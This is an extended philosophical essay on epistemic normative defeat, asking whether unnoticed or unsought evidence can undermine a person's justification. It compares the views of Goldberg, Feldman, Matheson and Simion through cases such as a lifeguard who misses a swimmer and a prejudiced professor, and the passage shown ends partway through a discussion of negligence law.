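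Benton considers whether Goldberg could say that Minh's justification falls part of the way on Tuesday, perhaps to 0.65, and the rest of the way on Friday. Goldberg would then have to explain how far it falls each time, which the ceiling principle doesn't do. He could also refuse to treat justification as a probability. A third option is to say that Minh becomes less justified in holding his belief on Tuesday, while his evidence for it becomes weaker on Friday.

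I see nothing incoherent in that, but it makes it hard to say what Minh should believe on Wednesday. Matheson makes this point with the case of Jackie, who believes that she and Jill need only apples, because she hasn't read the latest list. If her belief is unjustified, she presumably ought to have some other attitude. But suspending judgement doesn't seem right when she has strong reasons for the belief and none against it, and disbelieving it would be worse. Goldberg could say that Jackie needs to read the list, and that no attitude she adopts before then would be fully proper. This is plausible, but it makes the fault seem to lie in her inquiry, as his opponents claimed.

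Benton also suspects the account of circularity. Philosophers usually take justification to be necessary for knowledge, so an account of how people lose justification is part of an account of knowledge. Goldberg states normative defeat most briefly in a line Madison quotes: if a person should have known something, it is a defeater for her. That explains knowledge partly in terms of what someone should have *known*. The ceiling principle avoids this particular circle by referring only to evidence, but Benton thinks the problem is more fundamental.

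Benton imagines that you are at the pub with Blake when a friend texts to say that Blake is in the park. You haven't read the text, though perhaps you should have. It doesn't weaken your justification for believing that Blake is at the pub, because he is there with you. If you had only a note from Blake saying he was on his way to the pub, the unread text might well matter. Benton concludes that whether missing evidence defeats a belief can depend on whether the belief already counts as knowledge, so defeat cannot help to explain knowledge.

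A simpler explanation of the difference is that seeing Blake is much better evidence than a note from him. To use invented figures again, the text might lower the probability that he is at the pub from 0.999 to 0.998 if you can see him, and from 0.85 to 0.3 if you only have the note. The ceiling principle then gives roughly the right result in both cases without mentioning knowledge. This reply won't help anyone who follows Timothy Williamson in identifying a person's evidence with what she knows, because E would then already contain the fact that Blake is at the pub.

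### Keeping to the evidence a person has

On Feldman's view, Minh's belief was justified all along because it fitted his evidence. Whether he should have looked for more evidence was a practical or moral question that depended on things like his client's interests and his other work. None of these affected how likely it was that the law had changed.

This explains why a duty to look might be practical, but it doesn't settle what happens to a belief when someone neglects the duty. In Hilary Kornblith's 1983 example, a headstrong young physicist presents a paper in the hope of praise and pays so little attention to a colleague's devastating objection that he doesn't hear it. Kornblith thinks the physicist's continued belief is unjustified. Conee and Feldman tend to treat such failures as moral or professional. Graf answers that even if the fault is professional, it makes the physicist's ways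 of forming beliefs less reliable and affects what evidence he has. That is true, but an evidentialist can accept it, since a sleepless night would also make the physicist less reliable, and nobody thinks staying up late is an epistemic fault.

Goldberg had complained that the traditional view lets us criticise Jackie but not her belief, whereas Jill thinks that Jackie had *no right to believe* that they only needed apples. Matheson makes a larger concession here, agreeing that something is epistemically wrong with the belief. But he denies that every such flaw is a failure to fit the evidence, since a belief can fit the evidence perfectly and still be false. He calls a belief *robustly justified* when it fits the evidence and the believer has gathered evidence responsibly. On this account, Jackie's belief is justified but not robustly justified.

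He argues that knowledge requires only the ordinary kind of justification. Sally wants to watch a recorded football game and avoids all news of it, until a spiteful friend blurts out the score. She now knows the score, even though she did her best not to gather evidence.

Robust justification also covers negligence that the ceiling principle misses. Pat and Kat are economists whose job is to work out whether a tax plan will add to the deficit. Kat studies the plan for a month while Pat watches the World Cup. Pat then overhears Kat telling a friend in a bar that the plan will add to the deficit, so both of them know the answer. The research Pat skipped would only have supported her belief, so it doesn't defeat that belief, but her belief still seems to lack something that Kat's has.

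In *Against normative defeat* (2021), Nottelmann also says that people in the supposed cases of normative defeat keep their justification or knowledge, though it may be lucky or undeserved. If either he or Matheson is right, the dispute with Goldberg is narrower than it first appeared. Both sides can find fault with a negligent person's belief, but they disagree about whether it still has the kind of justification that knowledge requires.

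### The unopened letters

The cases of Minh and Jackie cannot settle that disagreement, because their beliefs are false and so couldn't be knowledge anyway. A better test is a case where the belief is *true* and the missing evidence is misleading. Madison discusses one from Gilbert Harman. Your friend Donald has gone to Italy for the summer, and you saw him off at the airport. He arranges for you to receive letters, postmarked San Francisco, saying that he is spending the summer there. Two of them are in a pile of post that you haven't opened. You correctly believe that he is in Italy, but Harman thinks you don't know it.

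John Pollock pointed out that if the letters were under your doormat, you would still know, even though they would be just as easy to get. He explains this by saying that we are socially expected to know what is in our post but not what is under the mat. This looks like good evidence for the duty-based view, since changing the expectation seems to change what a person knows while the effort needed to find the letters stays much the same.

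Kevin Meeker replied with the case of Amanda, whose plane makes an emergency landing in a country where everyone is expected to look under their doormats for messages. Nobody tells her about this custom, and it seems wrong to say that a letter under her hotel doormat could undermine her beliefs. Madison adds that if the locals had told her, the letter would count against her beliefs, and concludes that the difference comes from her evidence of the custom rather than from the expectation itself.

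This is too hasty. Being told about the custom gives Amanda a reason to look under the mat, but no evidence about where Donald is. That evidence is in the letter, which she hasn't read. So Madison still needs the claim that evidence Amanda lacks can affect her justification, which Feldman denies. He has at most shown that an expectation matters only if the person knows or ought to know about it. Goldberg could accept that, given how much weight he puts on practices that people acknowledge.

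Madison would rather say that you do know where Donald is and are lucky not to have opened the letters yet. Readers who share this intuition have little reason to believe in normative defeat of knowledge, at least in this case.

### Simion's reasons for calling the fault epistemic

Simion agrees with Goldberg that these failures are epistemic but disagrees with his explanation of why. An evidentialist can accept her argument that moral blame for ignoring a speaker presupposes an epistemic fault. The fault might be disbelieving what the evidence supports, or it might be not listening, which Matheson would count as irresponsible inquiry. Neither explanation depends on the claim that evidence a person lacks can take away their justification for a belief.

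Her other argument relies on Mary, the trusting wife who never suspects Dan of having an affair. Simion thinks Mary is clearly not justified in believing Dan is faithful, although morally she may be doing everything a loving spouse should. If so, the fault in her belief can't be moral.

This counts against the view that failing to notice is only ever a moral failing, but it is less of a problem for Feldman. Mary smelled the perfume and saw Dan with Alice, so her belief doesn't fit her evidence, unless her evidence includes only what she is thinking of at the moment. To test the claim about *seeking* evidence, we would need a case where the evidence hasn't reached her. Suppose there were no perfume and no coffees, only a hotel receipt in a desk drawer that Mary has never opened. Few people would say that the receipt made her trust in Dan unjustified. The problem with Mary's belief in the original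 case seems to be how she dealt with evidence that had already reached her.

### What each side must accept

Goldberg has to accept that two people with exactly the same evidence can differ in what they are justified in believing, because others expect more of one than of the other. Matheson shows how odd this can be with the example of Lenny, a lawyer who believes that his clients are liable and hasn't done the research that would show they aren't. The clients leave a message dismissing him, then ring back and tell the receptionist to ignore it, and Lenny hears about neither call. On Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief is unjustified at first, becomes justified when the clients dismiss him and is unjustified again when they change their minds. Goldberg might reply that a lawyer can still be criticised after his dismissal for work he had already neglected, but Goldberg's definition concerns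 what others are entitled to expect at the time.

Strict liability is also very demanding when carrying out a duty would uncover the truth. Edith, an editor, has never seen a manuscript without errors. Her job requires her to read a new one, and before doing so she believes that it contains some. It has none. Reading it would have shown her this, so Goldberg has to say that her belief is unjustified, even when she mentions it to a neighbour who expects nothing of her. On this view, it seems that nobody could have a justified false belief about anything that properly carrying out their duties would have settled.

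Goldberg's argument also requires that the person *should* have had the missing evidence, and Madison doubts that a legitimate expectation is enough to establish this. Melissa is entitled to expect the refuse collectors to empty her bins on Wednesday. If their lorry blows up on the way and kills them all, she was still entitled to expect them, but it is hard to believe that they ought to have come. By the same reasoning, swimmers may be entitled to expect the lifeguard whose sight has failed to see them, even if it isn't true that she should have seen the man in difficulty. In that case, her belief that everyone was safe would keep whatever justification it had.

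The evidentialist has to accept that ignorance can keep a belief justified. Suppose two doctors believe that stress causes ulcers. One reads the research on bacteria and dismisses it without good reason, and the other leaves his journals unread. The first doctor's belief is unjustified, but the second doctor's may be fully justified in the sense that knowledge requires, because he has avoided learning anything that would count against it. Matheson can add that it isn't robustly justified. Many people will find this inadequate, since the second doctor seems no better placed to hold his belief than the first.

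Simion hopes to avoid both sets of problems. In *Defeat*, she counts as a defeater any fact that a person is in a position to know and that makes her belief less probable on her evidence. Lenny's justification would then not depend on whether his clients telephone, because the calls don't change what he is in a position to know. But Simion also says that a doctor who hasn't kept up with research on ulcers is unjustified, because he lacks evidence that he could easily come to know and should have had *because he is a doctor*. His role still seems to help determine which evidence counts when evidence has to be sought.

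## The view that capacities set what must be noticed

Simion builds the capacity-based view on cases in which a person misses evidence that is right in front of her. When a doctor never looks at the journals, it is natural to ask whether finding the evidence was his job, because he failed to go and find it. That question seems less natural in Simion's cases.

### Alice and the professor

Besides Alice and her table, Simion describes a mathematics professor who believes that people of colour are less intelligent than white people. When he asks his class a question, his attention goes automatically to the white students, and he doesn't notice the Black students with their hands up. He concludes that Black students are not very active in class.

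A defender of duties can explain the professor's failure, since students are entitled to expect a teacher to share his attention fairly. That explanation doesn't apply to Alice. Simion wants one that covers them both, along with people like George, who does not believe a woman's directions to Glasgow Central station because he thinks women are not to be trusted, and Neda, who suspends judgement about vaccines because scientists sometimes get things wrong. The causes of these failures include prejudice, anxiety and inattention, and the evidence comes from testimony and inference as well as perception. According to Simion, all these people had excellent evidence easily available to them and did not take it up.

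Unlike the professor, who never saw the hands, George heard what the woman said and refused to draw the obvious conclusion. The professor and Alice are therefore better test cases than George for a view about noticing.

### A duty to nobody in particular

Simion holds that a person has a *duty to believe* something if sufficient evidence for it is available to her and nothing defeats that evidence. The name is confusing in this debate, because a person can have such a duty without owing anything to anyone. In her book, Simion usually calls it an "ought". She describes duties to believe as "very light", because a person can have one without much awareness of it or control over whether she fulfils it. Practical considerations can override such a duty, so someone may be free, all things considered, to ignore information that doesn't interest her. Simion leaves open how much evidence is sufficient.

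Most epistemologists would agree that good evidence *permits* a person to believe something. Simion (2024), in *Resistance to Evidence and Epistemic Proper Function*, argues that it also requires her to. Suppose Mary tells you that the train comes at eight, and someone equally reliable tells you that it comes at seven. The second report obliges you to stop being sure of eight, but because of Mary's report, you can't simply believe seven either. Simion reasons that a mere permission can't offset an obligation, so if Mary's report can offset the obligation created by the second report, it must create an obligation too.

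The argument's claim that permissions have no weight against obligations is doubtful. A no-parking sign obliges drivers not to park on a street, and a resident's permit lifts that obligation without obliging the resident to park there. Evidence might likewise permit someone to believe something they would otherwise have to doubt. Alice's case is more persuasive than the argument, since it seems wrong to say that she has merely declined to use a permission.

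### Evidence that has not reached the mind

For Simion, a fact e is evidence for p, for a particular person, when

1. she is in a position to know e; and
2. P(p | e) > P(p), where P is the probability on her total evidence.

She calls such facts *knowledge indicators*, because they bring a person closer to knowing p. Suppose the probability that some of the professor's Black students want to answer is 0.5 on the rest of his evidence, and 0.98 once we add that four of them have their hands up. The raised hands are then evidence for him, although he hasn't seen them, as long as he is in a position to know about them.

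On a strict reading, the second condition could never hold. If e is already part of someone's total evidence, P already reflects it, so adding it again changes nothing. The example avoids this problem by starting from the professor's other evidence, which is presumably what Simion intends.

Facts about a person's own mind can also be evidence. Having a visual experience of a table raises the probability that there is one, but wishing for a table does not. Even if a person's wishes for tables happened to coincide with there being tables, they would not raise the probability on *her* evidence unless she had some reason to think that the two coincided. Simion says the same of Norman, the clairvoyant in a well-known epistemological example, who has no idea that clairvoyance is reliable. His clairvoyant experience that the President is in New York is not evidence for him.

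All this depends on what it takes to be in a position to know something. Simion says that a person is in a position to know a fact if she has a capacity whose function is to generate knowledge, and which can easily take up that fact in cognisers of her type. The phrase "in cognisers of her type" is meant to keep the professor's prejudice from excusing him, since other people with minds like his could have seen the hands. Simion first offers this only as a sufficient condition, because people can also learn facts by inferring them from other facts. But it explains why the sunbather behind the dune had nothing to notice only if it is also a necessary condition, and later in the book she states it that way.

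### Three limits on what is available

The word "easily" in that definition accounts for the limits on available evidence: the kind and amount of information and the person's surroundings.

A fact can be out of reach because of the kind of information it is. Some facts, such as somebody's secret decision, are inaccessible. Others are accessible to a creature that cannot tell what they support. Simion's young son, for example, sees the car in the driveway but cannot tell what it is evidence for. An adult can tell without having any beliefs about probability. Simion says it is enough to treat the car as a sign, just as she can treat her cat as a friend without believing that it is one.

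Simion says that a person's evidence includes only as many facts as she could take up at one time, starting with the most easily available. This limit on amount means that a table directly in front of her is easy to take in, but one towards the edge of her visual field may not be.

Simion reports that Goldberg uses social norms to explain why we should read the newspaper on the table but not the letter under the doormat. Simion herself explains this by where written testimony is likely to turn up. Her explanation has the advantage of implying that people should notice what women say even in a society where they expect one another to ignore women, since what women say there is just as easy to hear.

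The newspaper is an awkward example for Simion, though. By her own usage, someone who has to pick it up and turn the pages is only in a position to *come to* know what it says. The explanation also has trouble with Amanda, the traveller whose plane lands in a country where people leave messages under doormats. Written testimony is likely to turn up under doormats there, so the letter under Amanda's mat seems available to her, although she has never heard of the custom. Simion could answer that the letter isn't available because Amanda would have to lift the mat, but a reader also has to open the newspaper.

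### Hearts, lungs and belief

The definitions tell us which facts are available, but not why anyone should take them up. Simion looks for the answer in biology. On the *etiological* theory of functions, what a thing is for depends on its history. Our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, this kept them alive, and that helps to explain why we have hearts. In general, a trait has the function of producing an effect if

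1. traits of that type produced the effect in the past;
2. the effect benefited the organism or its ancestors; and
3. this benefit helps to explain why the organism has the trait now.

In Simion's version, the kind of benefit determines the kind of function, so the heart has a biological function and art has an aesthetic one. She thinks that producing knowledge is a function of our minds because knowing where the predators and food were benefited our ancestors, and this helps to explain why we have such minds. She argues that it is their *main* epistemic function because knowledge is the most valuable epistemic state. Similarly, the heart's main function is to pump blood round the body rather than just to pump, since pumping orange juice would do us little good.

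A trait functions properly when it works in the way that fulfils its function reliably enough under normal conditions. For a human heart, this means beating between 40 and 100 times a minute. A heart that kept up its normal rate in a vat of orange juice would still be functioning properly, because what goes into it makes no difference. Lungs, by contrast, malfunction if they take in carbon dioxide instead of oxygen, or too little oxygen when there is plenty around. Simion thinks that minds are like lungs. Someone who turns wishes into beliefs has taken in the wrong thing, while Alice has failed to take in the available evidence. So a capacity for forming beliefs malfunctions if sufficient evidence for p is easily available to it and it does not produce the belief that p.

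This would solve the old puzzle of how there can be things that people ought to believe when they cannot believe things at will. Nobody chooses how her heart beats either, but there is still a way that it ought to beat. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* compares this solution with two others. Feldman says that believers ought to follow their evidence in the way that teachers ought to explain things clearly, because it is part of doing the job properly. Matthew Chrisman compares what people ought to believe to standards like "beds ought to be made by eight in the morning", which can be true whatever anyone is able to do about it. Simion finds both comparisons too weak, because even a Mafia boss has a job to do properly, and an unmade bed is not a serious failing. She thinks epistemic requirements matter more because knowing things is generally good for our survival.

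The comparison with lungs supports a requirement to take in *enough*, but not obviously a requirement to take in any particular thing. Healthy lungs breathe out much of the oxygen they breathe in. The professor's fault is that he missed certain facts that morning, not that he took in too few. Simion also cites research on neuroplasticity, the brain's tendency to change in response to its surroundings. Abnormally low plasticity is associated with slow learning and poor cognitive functioning. This is evidence that a mind must take things in to work properly, but not that every lapse is a malfunction.

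Simion wants single lapses to count as failures. One of her examples in *Resistance to Evidence* is failing, through tiredness, to notice a cup in plain view on a table. Yet a capacity that works "reliably enough" can sometimes fail, so it is not clear why missing one cup shows that anything has malfunctioned. She might say that the function only explains why evidence matters in general, and that availability determines which facts a person should have taken up. That seems reasonable, but then what a person must notice depends mostly on how availability is defined, and the comparison with lungs explains little of it.

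### Williamson: only what a person knows

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. Knowledge requires belief, and Alice does not believe that there is a table in front of her. So on this view the table is not part of her evidence, and she hasn't ignored any evidence she has.

Williamson's followers could add that people ought to respond to what they are in a position to know. Simion considers several accounts of what being in a position to know means. On one, a person is in a position to know whatever follows from, or is made probable by, what she already knows. But it is hard to see what Alice already knows that would support a conclusion about the table. The account also implies that people are in a position to know too much, including all the truths of arithmetic that follow from a few axioms.

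Another suggestion is that a person is in a position to know something if she would know it if she believed it. Simion tests this on Bill, who supports a bad president despite everything in the news. If Bill just added the belief that the president is bad to his other beliefs, it would clash with them too badly to be knowledge. We could imagine him with a different outlook, but then we should do the same for Ben, who lives on a secluded island where people have taught him to rely on astrology and he has no way of finding out that it doesn't work. With a different outlook, Ben would know that astrology doesn't work, so he would be as much at fault as Bill. This is a good objection in Bill's case, but the suggestion does better with Alice, who would presumably know that there was a table in front of her if she believed it.

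A third possibility is to count the evidence someone would have had with good habits of mind. Simion replies that a person with excellent habits can still resist evidence on a particular occasion.

Williamson argues against counting everything a person is in a position to know as evidence. Suppose a person can attend to any one of several facts but not to all of them, and some conclusion is probable only given all of them together. If her evidence included everything she was in a position to know, the conclusion would be probable on her evidence, even though she could never take in that evidence as a whole. Simion's limit on the amount of information avoids this result. She then tries to turn the example against him. Somebody tells a detective that John is a butler, that he is a very nice man with an impeccable record, and that a witness saw the only butler of that description stabbing the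 victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing the last part, and he concludes that John is innocent. Simion says Williamson would have to call this conclusion justified.

Williamson can reply that the detective presumably knows that somebody *told* him about the stabbing, and that this is strong evidence against John whether or not the detective believes what he heard. George likewise knows what the woman said about the station. Williamson's view faces a serious difficulty only when the agent knows nothing relevant, as with the professor.

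Counting experiences as evidence, as well as knowledge, doesn't help with the professor, because he doesn't experience the raised hands. Simion makes this point against Juan Comesaña, who holds that an experience gives a person evidence when she is justified in believing what it presents to her. If George becomes so sexist that he stops listening whenever a woman speaks, he no longer hears the directions. On Comesaña's view, he then has less evidence to ignore, so becoming more sexist has improved his epistemic position. This result is perhaps the best reason to think that some of a person's evidence has not yet reached her mind.

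### The believer's own competence

Virtue epistemologists explain what is good about a belief by the competence of the person who holds it. According to Kurt Sylvan and Ernest Sosa, a fact gives someone a reason to believe something only if she competently takes it up and processes it. Simion objects that, on this view, Alice has no reason to believe there is a table in front of her. John Turri's version is less strict and requires only that a person *have* some competent means of arriving at the belief. This seems to work for Alice if her eyes are good. But Simion points out that sexists, racists and wishful thinkers lack the relevant competence, so on Turri's version they would do nothing epistemically wrong when they fail to believe what is in front of them.

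A virtue epistemologist might answer that the professor does have the competence but his racism *masks* it, just as a vase in a room full of pillows is still fragile although nothing there will break it. Simion rejects this for two reasons. First, Ben also has a masked competence, because he would form beliefs sensibly if he left his island, yet he has not resisted any evidence. Second, what masks a disposition is normally outside the thing that has it. If we filled all the vase's pores with glue, it would be more natural to say that it was no longer fragile.

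The second reason is not very convincing in the professor's case. He sees the white students' hands without difficulty, so it would be odd to say he has lost the ability to see a raised hand. Turri also allows that we sometimes judge a person by what her type of agent can believe. Simion rejects this as an explanation of our intuitions about prejudiced people, but her own definition refers to cognisers of a person's type. Turri and Simion both explain what a person should have believed by what someone can do, and differ mainly over whose abilities matter.

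### What minds are for

Flores agrees that a mind can malfunction by failing to take things in, and thinks every theory of knowledge should allow for this. But she asks why the function of our minds should be to produce knowledge, rather than knowledge when it is useful and comforting fantasies when it isn't. The second function would meet the conditions on functions just as well. In support, she cites Eric Mandelbaum, who thinks we have a "psychological immune system" that protects us from despair, even if it keeps us ignorant, and Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who argue that evolution may have favoured some false beliefs. If they are right, Mary's mind may be working as it should when she smells perfume on her husband and thinks nothing of it.

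Since Simion classifies functions by the benefit they bring, she could say that these authors have described a biological function without addressing the epistemic one. Flores finds this hard to reconcile with a theory that explains functions by their contribution to survival. Simion's own argument adds to the difficulty, because the benefits she mentions, finding food and avoiding predators, would on her classification give the mind a *biological* function of producing knowledge.

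*Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* makes the more modest argument that if our minds have even a minor epistemic function, they can perform it well or badly, so there is a way they ought to work. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether the function includes learning things one would rather not know.

Flores suggests a better reply. Perhaps only some of our capacities have the function of producing knowledge, and other parts of the mind can mask them. Mary can read the signs as well as anyone, but her wish to be happy keeps her from using that ability. To accept this, Simion would have to give up her claim that masks come from outside. That does not seem a large concession, since she could still use the example of Ben against the virtue epistemologists.

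### From the organ to the person

A uterus has the function of receiving a fetus and nourishing it until birth, and we can say how a uterus ought to work. But as Flores points out, this puts no pressure on anyone who has one to get pregnant. By the same reasoning, even if Alice's visual system failed to do what it ought to do, it doesn't follow that *Alice* ought to have noticed the table.

Simion appeals to survival to supply the missing force. Flores answers that hoarding food in a famine also helps a person survive, and nobody thinks we ought to do it. The survival of the species is no better as a source of requirements on individuals, as the example of the uterus shows. Simion concedes part of this in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, where she says that if knowledge ever became harmful to us, she would give up the claim that epistemic requirements have special force. She expects our intuitions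 would change too.

She could also do without the special force. "Alice should have noticed the table" would then mean roughly that a properly working mind in her place would have noticed it. This may be enough if we only want to know what Alice was required to be aware of. It is less satisfying when the professor's students complain that he should have noticed them, because they are not reporting a fault in how his mind works. Goldberg can explain their complaint more easily. Flores herself would derive the force of epistemic requirements from our need to know whom we can rely on for knowledge. Capacities would still matter on her account, but because of what people need from one another, which is close to Goldberg's view.

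### Resistance after the evidence is in

People often resist evidence they have already taken in. Flores describes someone who reads a study that goes against her politics and then looks for reasons to distrust its authors, or thinks up other explanations for the data. Some of these explanations may be good, in which case the study supports its conclusion less strongly. She has neither overlooked the study nor treated a wish as evidence, so the comparison with lungs doesn't explain what she has done wrong.

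Simion's definition of malfunction does cover such people, at least when the evidence is still sufficient after they have processed it. A capacity malfunctions whenever enough evidence is available and the belief does not follow, whether the failure happens at the beginning or later. But Flores wants to know what proper processing consists in, and the definition only establishes that something has gone wrong. Simion is also wary of the psychology, because studies of politically motivated reasoning often fail to separate political identity from prior beliefs about the issue, and those beliefs can affect reasoning without any political motive. Flores accepts that many of the studies have other explanations but still finds it extremely plausible that motivated reasoning sometimes occurs.

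This affects what people ought to notice by inference. Mary took in the late evenings, the perfume and the coffees, but didn't infer what they indicated together. To explain why she should have, Simion needs an account of reasoning well in addition to an account of taking in evidence well. The cases of Alice and the professor are unaffected, because neither reached the stage of reasoning about the table or the hands.

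### Desire instead of function

Kornblith agrees with Simion that failing to gather evidence, or to respond to it, can make a belief unjustified, and he also wants to explain this in terms that fit with natural science. But his explanation starts from desire. According to *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, he holds that true beliefs help people get what they want, whatever that is, so everyone has a reason to care about truth, and a responsible person acts on that reason. His young physicist is unjustified because someone guided by a desire for truth would have listened to the colleague's objection.

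This gives Kornblith an answer to the example of the uterus. People's desires are their own, so whatever serves those desires gives a reason to the person, and not just to some part of them. Simion objects that the reason is only as good as the desire. True beliefs that help a heavy smoker keep smoking don't seem to have much value. She also thinks Kornblith relies too much on armchair reflection, because some psychologists have argued that people do better with slightly flattering beliefs about themselves. But her own claim that knowledge helps us survive is also empirical, and evidence of useful illusions is a problem for that claim too, even if she only needs it to be true in general.

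Simion's objection to the appeal to responsibility is stronger. A careful and honest thinker can ignore an important piece of evidence once, and the resulting belief is no better than a careless person's would be. Careless people also have plenty of justified beliefs, for example about whether there is milk in the fridge. The inattentive lifeguard may have been conscientious every other day of her career, but she should still have noticed the swimmer. Kornblith could reply that he is assessing what a person did on a particular occasion, not her character. Simion would then ask what made the person's conduct irresponsible. She suspects the answer will be that the person *should* have paid attention, which is what Kornblith set out to explain.

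Simion denies that we need to appeal to responsibility even when a person has to go and find the evidence, where it seems a more natural explanation. Simion describes two doctors who still believe that stress causes stomach ulcers. One works in a remote village with no internet, and colleagues who have always been reliable assure him that nothing has changed. The other works in a big city, where there is plenty of evidence that new studies exist, but he doesn't care enough to look into them. Simion thinks that only the city doctor's belief is unjustified, because the evidence available to him, unlike the village doctor's, puts him in a position to know that he should read the new research.

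A paint chemist in the same city could find out about the studies just as easily, but that would not mean *he* should read them. In her book, Simion allows for this by letting social roles affect which evidence counts as available.

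## Whether the individual's own abilities count or those of a normal person

Simion measures what is available to a person by what people of her type can easily take in. On this measure, the swimmer was available to the lifeguard whose sight has failed, because any normal adult in her chair would have seen him. But she could not have seen him however hard she tried, and one can argue from this that she did not have to notice him.

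### The argument from "ought implies can"

For any person S and any fact p, the argument runs:

1. If S ought to notice p, then S can notice p.
2. S cannot notice p.
3. So it is not the case that S ought to notice p.

The first premise applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". People usually defend it by saying that requirements are meant to guide us, and that it is pointless to guide someone towards what she cannot do. Philosophers who want the norms of belief to fit human limitations already rely on some version of it. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* points out that they don't require anyone to be logically omniscient, because nobody could be. But the principle is open to doubt. A tenant who has gambled away the rent arguably still ought to pay it, and people normally say "you should have noticed" too late to guide anyone.

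Whether the second premise is true depends on what "can" means, and the argument works only if the word means the same in both premises. It shouldn't mean "can at will", since people don't notice things at will and don't, for example, decide to hear a doorbell.

Suppose it means being able to notice p on that very occasion, given everything about S at the time, including what she is thinking about. The inattentive lifeguard perhaps could not have noticed the swimmer either, because her mind was on the quarrel. The second premise would then be true of almost everyone who has ever missed anything, and the first would imply that they are all excused. Anyone who thinks that people sometimes should have noticed what they missed has to reject the first premise on this reading.

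"Can" could instead refer to a general ability, like the ability to swim, which a swimmer keeps while she is asleep. This reading seems to draw the right distinction between the inattentive lifeguard, who has the ability to see people in the water, and the lifeguard with failed sight, who has lost it. But the sunbather behind the dune has good eyes too, so on this reading the argument does not explain why he had nothing to notice.

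People who use the argument probably mean something in between, namely what S could notice from where she is, with the senses and skills she has, if she paid attention. The table lists this alongside the other possibilities, including the one Simion prefers.

| | General ability? | Able from that place, if they pay attention? | Would a normal adult in that place be able to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive lifeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
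| Lifeguard with failed sight | No | No | Yes |
| Sunbather behind the dune | Yes | No | No |
| Professor who overlooks Black students | Yes | Disputable | Yes |

The middle column's verdicts on the beach case are natural, but the professor is harder to place. If his prejudice limits his abilities, as his eyesight does, he cannot notice the raised hands, but if it is only a bad way of directing his attention, he can. The meaning of "can" doesn't settle which description is right. Manwaring (2019) argues similarly in *Capacity and Culpability* that, when we are deciding how culpable a criminal defendant is, metaphysics alone cannot determine what he was incapable of.

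The lifeguard could have had her eyes tested in the spring, just as Minh could have checked the law beforehand, but this shows only that she ought to have had the test. It does not show that she was required to notice the swimmer, because she had no means of noticing him when he got into difficulty. If the disease developed between two tests, having both would not have helped.

### Incompetent teachers and clocks that strike late

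Feldman's *role oughts*, the things a person ought to do because of a position she holds, are an exception to the first premise. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* quotes him as saying that incompetent teachers "may be unable to do what they ought to do". They still ought to explain things clearly, because that is their job. By the same reasoning, the lifeguard ought to notice swimmers in trouble while she is on duty, however bad her eyesight has become.

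Feldman is concerned with the role of a believer, which everybody has. Believers ought to follow their evidence, and the lifeguard follows hers when she scans the water, sees nothing wrong and believes that everyone is safe. So she does well as a believer, even though she does badly as a lifeguard. If she failed to notice something she should have, she failed only in her job.

It is also unclear how severe an inability must be before a role ought no longer applies. If a teacher had a stroke in the middle of term and lost his speech, people would say that somebody else ought to take the class, but hardly anyone would say that *he* ought to be explaining fractions. Feldman's incompetent teacher seems different, perhaps because we suspect that he could improve with effort or training. If so, the example is appealing partly because of abilities that the teacher still has. Feldman could answer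 that the stroke in effect removed the other teacher from his role, but then losing her sight may have removed the lifeguard from hers.

Chrisman limits the principle in another way. He thinks some version of it may apply to what people ought to *do*, but not to how things ought to *be*. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour and a child ought to be able to tie her shoes by the age of seven, and both claims can be true even if a particular clock or child can't do these things. Being aware of something is a state, so perhaps the lifeguard ought to be aware of the swimmer in the same sense.

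That may well be true, but it no longer requires anything of her in particular. If a lifeguard cannot see, the duty to act may fall to whoever runs the beach and should have arranged eye tests, just as a clock's owner has to fix it when it strikes late. Chrisman's shoe example also relies on what is normal. Most children can tie their laces by seven, and we would not apply that standard to a child who had lost the use of her hands.

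### Who belongs to the kind

Simion accepts that "ought" implies "can", but on her restricted version, an obligation implies only that someone's *kind* of cogniser has the capacity to meet it. George, who distrusts women, may be unable to believe a woman who tells him the way to the station. He still ought to believe her, because other adults with his cognitive capacities can.

This avoids making prejudice its own excuse, but every person belongs to many kinds, and Simion has to say which one counts. She puts her three-year-old son in a different kind from adults, so it isn't the human species. If being three makes a difference, being blind might too, and the lifeguard would then have had nothing to notice. George could also ask why prejudiced people aren't a kind. If we keep narrowing the kinds this way, each person ends up as the only member of her own kind, and the standard is individual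 after all.

Simion takes the relevant "can" to mean what an average or typical cogniser can do. But averages depend on the population. In a country where nearly everybody has learned to disregard women, the average adult may be unable to believe them, so George could escape the requirement to do so by moving there. Simion would do better to rely on her other idea, that the standard comes from minds that work *properly*. A healthy three-year-old's mind works properly for his age, but George's does not.

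The lifeguard's eyes do not work properly either. On the theory of functions that Simion uses, an organ keeps its function when it breaks down, so the lifeguard's eyes are still for seeing, and she is still among the people who ought to have seen the swimmer. Someone born without eyes has no such organ and presumably is not among them. It is hard to believe that what blind people have to notice depends on whether their eyes don't work or they were born without any.

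Old age makes the difficulty worse. Hearing and memory usually decline, so a healthy woman of ninety will miss things that a healthy woman of thirty would catch. If normal stages of life count as kinds, as they do for children, the older woman has done nothing wrong. But dementia is a disease rather than a normal stage of life, so a ninety-year-old who has it would be held to the standard of healthy people her age, and she ought to remember that her daughter came this morning. It sounds wrong to ask this of her, even though it sounds right as a description of how memory should work.

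Expertise raises the standard for what someone must notice if she is compared with other experts. A radiologist can see a faint shadow on an X-ray that most adults would miss. She doesn't have to notice it if the standard is what a normal adult can see, but it seems that she does if the standard is what a normal radiologist can see, even after she has retired and is glancing at a film on a friend's kitchen table. Most people would want to know whether she was reading the X-ray for a patient, but that is a question about her duties.

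### A haystack and a learner driver

To decide cases, courts have to choose which kind of person sets the standard. In negligence law, a person who owes others a duty of care is liable if he harms them by failing to take the care that an ordinarily careful person would have taken. Taking care often means noticing a danger, so the standard includes the ordinary person's ability to notice it.

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), the courts refused to measure defendants by their own abilities. According to the law report, Justia's *Vaughan v. Menlove*, Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two of Vaughan's cottages. The hay was in such a state that people repeatedly warned him over five weeks that it might catch fire. The stack was insured, and when someone advised him to take it down, he said that "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, but this may have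 made matters worse. The stack heated up until it caught fire, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

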